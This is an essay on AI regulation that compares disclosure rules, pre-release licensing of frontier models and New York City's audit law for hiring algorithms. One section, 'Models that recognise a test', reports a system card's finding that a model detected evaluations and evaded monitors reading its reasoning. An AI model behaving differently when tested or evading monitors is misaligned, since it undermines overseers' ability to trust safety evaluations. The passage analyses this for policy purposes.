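In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) criticise disclosure but do not argue for approval or offer any other general replacement. They say only that policymakers must sometimes "bite the bullet" and work out which problems need a real regulatory response. They are suspicious of rules prompted by shocking stories. One of their examples is a licensing system, the committees that must approve research on human subjects, which people justify by citing Nazi doctors and the American government's syphilis research at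 Tuskegee. People who want to license AI can use the book's criticism of disclosure, but they still need their own argument that a licence would work better.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

A disclosure that nobody reads mostly wastes money. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure could also leave people worse off. It studied conflicts of interest, as when a doctor recommends a drug and takes consulting fees from its manufacturer. The usual remedy is to make the doctor tell the patient.

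Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

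Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed the jars' value accurately, and the others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In half of the groups with conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed their incentive to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
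| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 |

Conflicted advisers overstated the value of a jar by $2 when the conflict was secret and by $6 when the estimator knew about it. The researchers also paid advisers to give an accurate private estimate of each jar. Their suggestions exceeded these estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by more than $7 with it.

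*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest left the advisers with more money and the estimators with less. Estimators who knew of the conflict did not discount the advice enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. A later experiment, in which people guessed the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, gave similar results.

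The advisers probably exaggerated more to compensate because they expected the estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned. In a follow-up study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict of interest. Similarly, Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a court is less likely to strike down an oppressive contract term if the company disclosed it in the required form.

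The estimators struggled because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted to push their answer in a particular direction. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

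Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, with one roll clearly better than the other. Some advisers stood to gain if the person chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52 per cent of people chose it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81 per cent if the adviser had disclosed it. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable turning it down, apparently because a refusal would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow bad advice if they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from somebody else.

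Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when clients can punish a bad adviser or when advisers have a reputation to protect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In one of them, an adviser who gave bad advice always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. In practice, a patient can rarely tell whether a doctor's advice was biased, and the doctor may sincerely believe that advice.

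Cain is defending his own experiments here, but the two sets of results are compatible. Disclosure seems to work better when somebody can check the advice and penalize the adviser for getting it wrong. Reputation alone may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider, and still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse.

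These experiments cast doubt on the common assumption that a disclosure rule can't do harm. They don't show that AI developers would become more reckless if they had to disclose risks, because a student advising a stranger about a jar of coins is in a very different situation from a company publishing a safety report.

### Restaurant grades, hedge funds and accounting rules

Guha and colleagues draw on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's article for three tests of an effective disclosure. First, readers must be able to understand it, which usually means plain language and a standard form that allows comparison. Second, they must be able to act on it. For example, fuel economy figures are much more useful to someone choosing between two similar minivans than to someone choosing between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. Third, somebody must be able to verify the disclosure.

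Food labels are poorly verified. American regulators long ago stopped testing random samples of food against the labels. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Guha and colleagues expect published descriptions of AI models to fail in the same way if nobody can check them.

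Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades do well on all three tests. The county puts a card with the grade in the restaurant's window, where customers see it just before deciding whether to go in. Anybody can understand the grade, and there is usually somewhere else to eat. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who are skeptical of disclosure rules, cite a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie and accept that the cards seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve their hygiene. Later researchers have challenged Jin and Leslie's result, so the grades are a promising but unproven example.

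Even if the grades did work, they are weak evidence for letting companies report on themselves, because a public body, not the restaurant, judges the kitchen against a standard and publishes the result. This makes the grade card a form of certification as well as disclosure.

Simple ratings can also go wrong. Some American health authorities have published report cards on hospitals and doctors, including their patients' death rates. One way to get a better score was to avoid difficult cases. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues, which found that providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients. Costs rose and results got worse, especially for sicker people.

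In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reviewed many disclosure policies. Loewenstein and colleagues summarise the research as showing that when disclosures such as health and safety warnings bring benefits, these are more likely to come from changes in what the disclosing companies do than from changes in what readers do. A restaurant may clean its kitchen because it fears a bad grade, which also protects customers who never look at the grade in the window. So a disclosure law can work even if few people read the disclosures. It matters more whether the company expects any reader to make trouble for it, and whether becoming safer is the easiest way to avoid that trouble.

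Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2013) studied what happened when international accounting standards became compulsory. They found, according to Guha and colleagues, that the benefits were concentrated in places where regulators had also stepped up enforcement. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the enforcement, which makes it hard to credit the reporting rules alone.

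Colleen Honigsberg, one of Guha's co-authors, studied disclosure by hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. Her 2019 study found that disclosure led the funds to change their internal governance and report more accurately, even without enforcement by a regulator. But the readers were sophisticated investors who knew what to look for and had a lot of money at stake, unlike most consumers reading about a complicated product.

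### People who never chose the product

Almost everyone in these studies was making a decision that mainly affected themselves, such as a borrower taking on interest or a diner risking food poisoning. Loewenstein and colleagues place their work within a wider study of "internalities", meaning costs that people impose on themselves by mistake. Better information might correct such mistakes. But a customer who perfectly understands the risk of a catastrophe can still have good reason to buy, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

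Suppose a product is worth $100 to each of a million customers. It also has one chance in a thousand of causing an accident that would cost $1 trillion, spread evenly over a country of 330 million people. The company publishes all this in plain language, and independent inspectors confirm it.

Together the customers gain $100 million, while the expected cost to the country is $1 billion, so the product does ten times as much harm as good. But each person's share of that cost is only about $3, which a selfish customer will accept for a $100 benefit. Refusing would not save the customer the $3, because the company would still sell to the other 999,999. The remaining 329 million people bear nearly all the risk, but they are not customers and have no say in whether the product is bought.

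The company in this example has given its customers a disclosure that is understandable, actionable and verified, but the disclosure makes no difference because the people who can choose have little reason to choose differently. Simpler labels and better education would not change that. This is a stronger argument against relying on disclosure than the fact that people don't read software licences, because it holds even if everyone reads every disclosure.

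For pollution, Guha and colleagues similarly call transparency a "meager substitute" for more direct measures, such as carbon taxes and investment in cleaner power. Neither is a licence. The argument about bystanders shows that someone must make the company take bystanders' losses into account, but a tax, a liability rule or a ban might do that instead of a licence.

### Investors, insurers, journalists and regulators as readers

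Company disclosures reach investors, journalists, insurers and regulators as well as customers, and these other readers can put pressure on a company in ways that help everyone.

Securities law is the best example of disclosure working. Few small shareholders study a company's accounts, but professional analysts do, and their conclusions affect the share price, which anybody can understand. Investors who dislike the news can sell at once, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Guha and colleagues point out that disclosure may work in this market because of these conditions, many of which don't exist elsewhere.

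Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers make disclosure useful to other consumers. They think experts would often get the information anyway, and that a company can satisfy them without helping anyone else. For example, a notice in the cable company Comcast's fine print let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote in within 30 days, but only customers who read it could benefit.

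Their objection about separate treatment is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because a company cannot prevent a pandemic only for the people who read its safety report. If a newspaper or pension fund shames the company into adopting better safeguards, people who have never heard of the company are safer too.

The bigger difficulty is that these readers' interests differ from the public's. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If the company in the example is worth $10 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin costs its shareholders $10 million in expectation, a hundredth of the expected cost to the country. They would want to go ahead for any expected gain above $10 million. An insurer's loss is also capped, at the policy limit. Pressure from investors and insurers therefore has the same weakness that *Certified Safe* finds in liability.

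Journalists can draw attention to dangers that investors would tolerate, but they cannot compel anyone to act. A company may give way to protect its reputation, or it may wait for the story to pass. Disclosure can also help expert readers whose interests conflict with the public's. Guha and colleagues cite a study of compulsory petrol price disclosure, which found that publishing prices made it easier for stations to coordinate and weakened competition, particularly in poorer areas.

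Regulators are the most promising readers of disclosures because they are supposed to represent the bystanders, and they can also learn from disclosures over time. Guha and colleagues suggest that people would learn much about which AI harms are common from public reports like those the FDA collects about drugs. Officials could then write better rules. This is a strong argument for disclosure where harms are frequent and fairly small, because early cases give warning of later ones.

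The case for disclosure is less convincing for a rare catastrophe, which may give no useful warning before it happens. A regulator would have to act on test results or near misses, and it needs legal power to do so. New York City's law on hiring algorithms and the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois all require AI companies or their customers to disclose information, but whether a reader can act on that information depends on the rest of the law. If officials may stop a release because of what they read, they have a veto, and the law no longer relies on disclosure alone.

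## Proposals to license frontier AI before release

Licensing proposals for frontier AI would let regulators decide whether a model can be released, a power that disclosure laws do not give them. Most supporters of licensing base their case on catastrophic risk. Many critics accept much of that argument but doubt that officials could tell which models to refuse.

### The argument from catastrophic risk

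Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A failure of a frontier model could do vast harm that nobody could reverse.
2. The developer knows more about the model than its customers, the government or the public.
3. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a firm from risking more harm than it could pay for.
4. Information released beforehand does not stop a dangerous model by itself.

Proponents conclude that the law should forbid a model's release until an official has reviewed the evidence and approved it. They must also assume that the review would catch enough dangerous models to justify the burden it imposes. Most objections concern that assumption.

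*Certified Safe* bases its claim about harm largely on warnings from people who build AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Theft would make the harm harder to reverse. A trained model amounts to a single computer file, and whoever copies it has a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

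Economists had studied the choice between lawsuits and regulation long before anyone proposed to license AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which is better:

- whether officials or private parties know more about the risky activity;
- whether the people who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- whether they might never face a lawsuit;
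- how much each system costs to run.

Two considerations clearly favour regulating frontier AI over relying on liability. A developer could not pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and the victims might never find out which model the attacker had used. Administrative costs usually favour liability, since courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator must also examine harmless products.

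When one party knows more about a risk than the regulator does, that is also usually a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the decision to the party that knows most. This is a problem for the argument above, which treats the developer's superior knowledge as a reason for approval. Supporters can reply that approval makes the developer run tests and hand over the results, so the official learns what the developer knows. But that works only if the tests reveal the danger, and the developer of a frontier model may not understand the danger either.

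In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that it is generally best to use both. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and firms facing only liability take too little care because they may escape paying for harm. In a 1983 working paper, Shavell also wrote that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

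The government could also constrain firms directly without licensing them, by setting safety standards and fining firms that break them. But a fine imposed after a catastrophe, like a lawsuit, can recover no more than the firm's assets. Officials would therefore have to enforce the standards before any harm happened, through inspections or a veto over release.

### What a lawsuit deters and what a review costs

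Suppose a firm worth $50 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. If the disaster happens, the courts can take no more than the whole firm, so its expected liability is at most 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. If its owners care only about money, they will want to release the model for any expected profit above that.

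The firm would also spend too little on safety. Suppose extra safeguards cost $1 billion and halve the risk. They would reduce expected harm to society by $5 billion but reduce the firm's expected liability by at most $0.25 billion, so the firm would have no financial reason to buy them.

Now suppose the firm needs an agency's approval. Assume that each month of delay loses $1 billion in combined value to the model's users and developer, and that the agency refuses any model it finds dangerous in testing. The table gives the expected net benefit of the review in billions of dollars.

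| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | Two-month review | Six-month review | Twelve-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +8 | +4 | −2 |
| 60% | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| 30% | +1 | −3 | −9 |

A six-month review breaks even if the tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous models. If they catch fewer, society would be better off without the review, even though the firm's liability is still far too small. If the agency also mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of safe models, each worth $20 billion, that costs almost another $1 billion per application.

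A refusal also prevents less harm if somebody else soon releases an equally dangerous model. More generally, the gate is worth having if

*p* × *H* × *s* × *e* > *D* + *R*

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *H* is the harm, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and *e* is the share of the harm that a refusal really prevents. *D* is the cost of delay and testing, and *R* is the cost of refusing safe models. If the tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous models but half of the harm would happen anyway, the benefit is $3 billion. That would justify a review of three months at most, before counting mistaken refusals.

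The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, even a perfect test does not justify more than a month's delay. If it is 5 per cent, a test that catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models justifies a delay of fifteen months. In every case, the firm could pay for at most a twentieth of the harm, which is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone. But whether to require approval before release depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

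### The proposals of 2017 and 2023

Andrew Tutt made an early proposal in a 2017 law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a new agency would use safety studies and other evidence to review and approve algorithms before they went on the market. Most AI systems at that time did only one task, which would have made them easier to review.

The idea attracted much more attention in 2023, after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May that he supported licensing. In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk situations.

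To get a licence under the framework, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, governing data, testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. These conditions mostly concern how the company is run. The outline did not specify which test results would make a model too dangerous to release.

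*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of why frontier models might need special rules. It described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

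"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. The options for enforcing compliance included licensing and a supervisor with power to find and punish violations. The paper described voluntary certification as helpful but probably not enough.

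The proposed standards included assessing a model's dangerous abilities, letting outside experts examine it, and deciding in advance how the results would affect release. A developer might release low-risk models freely, release riskier ones with safeguards, and withhold the most dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to repeat the assessment if they learned something important after release. They acknowledged that many of these practices were still undeveloped and that too much regulation could hold back useful products.

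### Salvador's scheme from training to release

*Certified Safe* describes how an approval agency might work from day to day. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy that would borrow most of its procedures from the FAA.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Exempts most projects below 10^26 operations |
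| Before training | Submits its design, forecasts and security plans | Grants or refuses a *training authorisation* |
| Training | Tests the model at intervals | Compares the results with the forecasts and can order a pause |
| Showing compliance | Tests the finished model against agreed requirements | Checks the evidence and grants or refuses a *deployment card* |
| After release | Repeats tests and reports incidents | Inspects the developer and can fine it or withdraw approval |

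The forecasts are the most original part of the scheme. Before training a model, the developer has to predict how well it will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. If the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training, the agency's board could stop the run until the developer had revised its forecasts and strengthened its security.

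This gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's ability means paying for security they don't need and underestimating it risks a pause.

While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on a *certification basis*, the list of requirements that the finished model must meet. In aviation, such lists can be precise. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway. Unusual aircraft designs also get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Agreeing on the list during training saves time later, which matters if each month of delay costs $1 billion.

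After training, the developer runs the agreed tests and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it or ask to release it in a more limited setting where that requirement does not apply.

The deployment card then states who may use the model and under what conditions, and every other use is illegal. A card might allow access through the developer's website but not publication of the weights. The developer also receives instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

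Salvador grades twelve difficulties with the scheme by depth. Five are "deep", meaning that the scheme needs much more work before it could succeed. They are unauthorised deployment, writing the list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, the weakening of compute thresholds, and the effect of delay on America's lead in AI. The second and third concern the central task of deciding whether a model is safe.

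### How delegated certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

Salvador praises the FAA's record, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, whose design the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

The FAA has long let some of a manufacturer's employees judge, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the rules, because it lacks the staff to check everything. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing dangerously high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to work at low speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft.

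In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training MAX pilots needed. The group did not know about the low-speed change, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS and the crew lost control. *Certified Safe* notes that Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and that it had also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from a requirement about crew alerts.

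The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it relied on Boeing for information and much of the checking. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while only about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government. Salvador suggests that an understaffed agency could pass much of the work to applicants and use automated tests from the developers it trusts more, but the MAX is a good reason to be wary of this.

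Some differences from Boeing's case might help. Salvador would have the agency build up its own private tests and would protect employees who report wrongdoing. AI developers also release new models every year or two, so they have more reason than Boeing to stay on good terms with the regulator. But that incentive could fail if a developer expected one release to bring so much money or power that later approvals seemed unimportant.

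### Whether the danger justifies a licence

Guha and colleagues compare the fear of AI-designed weapons with a 2010 panic about synthetic biology. After the biologist Craig Venter announced a life form with a computer-designed genome, Congress held a hearing and commentators worried that amateurs would make deadly viruses at home. A later study found that most amateurs were still learning basic techniques and that their culture of openness made it hard for anyone dangerous to join unnoticed.

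This is a fair warning against legislating in a panic, but weak evidence that the risk from AI is too small to justify requiring a licence. In the worked example, the catastrophe does not happen 99 times out of 100, so one would expect a long series of apparent false alarms even if the requirement were worth having.

More specifically, they object that a licence might cover the wrong systems. They cite an experiment in which researchers used a small drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A licence for large language models would not have covered that program.

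Anderljung and colleagues discuss the same experiment and deliberately exclude such programs from their definition of frontier AI. They think narrower laws should deal with software whose dangerous use is obvious. Both points seem right to me, or at least compatible, because a frontier licence could reduce one source of danger without reducing others.

### What the agency would be approving

An AI model, unlike a drug molecule, can change after approval, so it is hard to say when a changed model counts as a new product. It is also hard to say who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the company offering a model to the public may not be the one that built it. That company may lack the information needed to test the model properly.

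Someone could steal or misuse a model that fails its tests even if it is never released, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually endangers nobody. Salvador's requirement of permission before training addresses this risk, but the agency would then have to supervise far more than releases.

Guha and colleagues add that tests before sale work best when they imitate how people will use the product, as car crash tests imitate common accidents. For a general-purpose model, the agency would have to write standards without knowing what people would use it for. It would also have to decide which updates need a new application. Requiring one for every update would delay fixes, while exempting updates would let a developer change an approved model substantially.

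Salvador's deployment card partly addresses this by tying approval to a particular setting. A model for trusted employees, for example, might need fewer bias tests than a public one. But a public assistant is useful because people can ask it almost anything, so naming the setting does not narrow its uses much.

### Risks without reliable probabilities

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches partly by calculating expected casualties, which must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. Salvador doubts that anyone could give a comparable figure for a frontier model.

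Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons for this. Sometimes people can list what might go wrong but cannot say how likely each outcome is. With AI, they may not even be able to complete the list. Regulators also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, officials ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

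This objection applies to the worked example, where the case for a gate depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent. But uncertainty is not a reason for immediate release either, since the developer doesn't know the probability any better. Salvador suggests that an agency could require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable without calculating an exact figure. The agency would still need some way to decide how much delay is reasonable.

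Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. They would rather start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them. But they acknowledge that people may not be able to recover and learn from the most severe failures.

### Models that recognise a test

Approval also assumes that a model behaves in tests much as it will after release. A similar assumption failed in car regulation when Volkswagen installed software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, but not in normal driving, in 11 million vehicles. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

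An AI model might behave differently under test even if nobody at the company intended it. Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and there is now more direct evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which covers the model's safety tests, reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

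A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model could tell it was being tested, although recognising a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. Keeping the tests secret from the developer would not solve this, since the model might recognise an unfamiliar test from its artificial setting. Regulators could use more realistic tests or study the model's internal workings, and Carpenter and Ezell recommend combining several methods.

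Similar doubts apply to tests for biological weapons risk. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large advance before it happened.

The forecasts in Salvador's proposal are meant to detect sudden advances, because a model that outperforms its forecast gets more scrutiny. They would help only if the dangerous ability affected the scores the developer forecast. A model could improve as expected on general science questions and still become unexpectedly good at one step in making a weapon.

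In the worked example, all these problems reduce the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, though not to zero. A short review can be worth having even if the tests are poor, but these problems make a long review hard to defend.

### Cheaper training, evasion and incumbents

A compute threshold is supposed to keep the agency's workload small, but it becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 projection by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre estimated that training a model with the abilities implied by the 10^26 threshold then cost more than $150 million, and would cost about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

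A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls 64-fold in four years. If chips also deliver twice as much computation per dollar every two years, each unit of computation costs a quarter as much after four years. Together these trends would cut the cost of achieving that ability by a factor of 256, from $150 million to about $600,000.

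Salvador proposes several tiers of regulation, ranging from reporting duties alone to full certification. This would limit the agency's workload, but it would not settle what to do about a cheap model that was as dangerous as an expensive one.

The cost of applying would also hurt small developers most. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $1.1 billion, and they fear that AI licensing would similarly protect large companies from competition. This is some reason to be suspicious when the head of a leading AI company asks for licences.

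Salvador considers the burden on small firms a "shallow" problem, because few would reach the threshold and the government could subsidise those that did. But that depends on the threshold continuing to exclude small firms, and Salvador considers the weakening of the threshold a deep problem.

Salvador considers unauthorised deployment harder to prevent than unauthorised training. Very large training runs use data centres that officials can find and inspect. Once a model exists, however, a company could secretly copy it for its own engineers, or get one model approved and offer customers another.

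Developers could also move abroad. Guha and colleagues say governments have found software exports so hard to control that they concentrate on hardware. Carpenter and Ezell offer an encouraging precedent from drug regulation, where European regulators were once less strict than the FDA but gradually moved towards American standards instead of competing to be laxer. Waiting for other countries to catch up may be more dangerous with AI, though, because a model released in one country can help someone do harm in another.

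### Licensing the developer instead of the model

Some of these problems seem easier to solve if the law regulates companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for rules that apply to the largest developers, which the government could identify by their spending on AI research. A company would not escape such rules by training a capable model with less computation. The rules could also cover a company's security and its internal use of unreleased models.

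Bank regulation already works partly this way. American regulators receive hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Nothing comparable exists for AI developers. An agency that monitored a developer continuously would also have less to learn when a new model was ready, which could shorten the review.

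Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about whom to regulate, and it could support reporting duties as easily as a licence. A rule based on size can also miss a small company with an important model. OpenAI, for example, was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. Guha and colleagues criticise a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham on this ground, because it would have required licences only for companies with many users and large sales.

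A well-run company can still make a dangerous model. If officials approve the company but have no power over its individual releases, they may learn that a model is dangerous before it is released and still be unable to stop the release.

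## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has the same weakness, though it deals with much smaller harms than frontier AI might cause. The law, which the City Council passed in 2021, requires employers to test certain hiring software for bias and publish the results, but they may keep using software that does badly. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it provides some of the earliest evidence of how companies respond when they have to publish AI test results.

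### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for a job or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly, so the law applies only if an employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion.

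Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for a different selection process. The employer does not have to grant that request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to.

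Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes the law as a prohibition on using a tool without a recent audit, a published summary and the required notices. Unlike in a licensing system, no official reviews the audit before the tool is used, and no audit result rules out its use. This law allows an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.2 to publish that figure and keep using the tool.

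Other discrimination laws still apply. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination that should be investigated. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 therefore complies with the city's law but also gives potential plaintiffs useful evidence.

### A search of 391 employers

Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The researchers listed mainly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with some large internship providers. They removed those far from New York and picked 391 of the remaining 511 at random. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs.

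The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. Only 26 replied, and their replies revealed two more audits.

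Of the 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures are not compliance rates. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. Others might be waiting for an auditor, unaware of the law, or hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

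Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was lawfully exempt. If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that 90 per cent had complied, but if it covered 200, only 9 per cent had. The study does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

The results in the published audits were also suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors told the same research group that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began looking, though it may have stopped using the tool.

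This is consistent with lawyers advising clients that a city fine is cheaper than a discrimination suit. It is a good reason not to treat the published ratios as typical, though it doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad audits.

DCWP's rules let employers omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because results for small groups are unreliable. About a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that employers may also exclude certain periods from the data if they say so, and that the rules let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

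### The State Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

DCWP can demand records that students cannot, so it might have been able to find out which employers were breaking the law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations involved issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published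 audits. DCWP's review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find the others, but it received few. One blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the total at two in two years. Applicants rarely know that a program has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Those who did try to complain might not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

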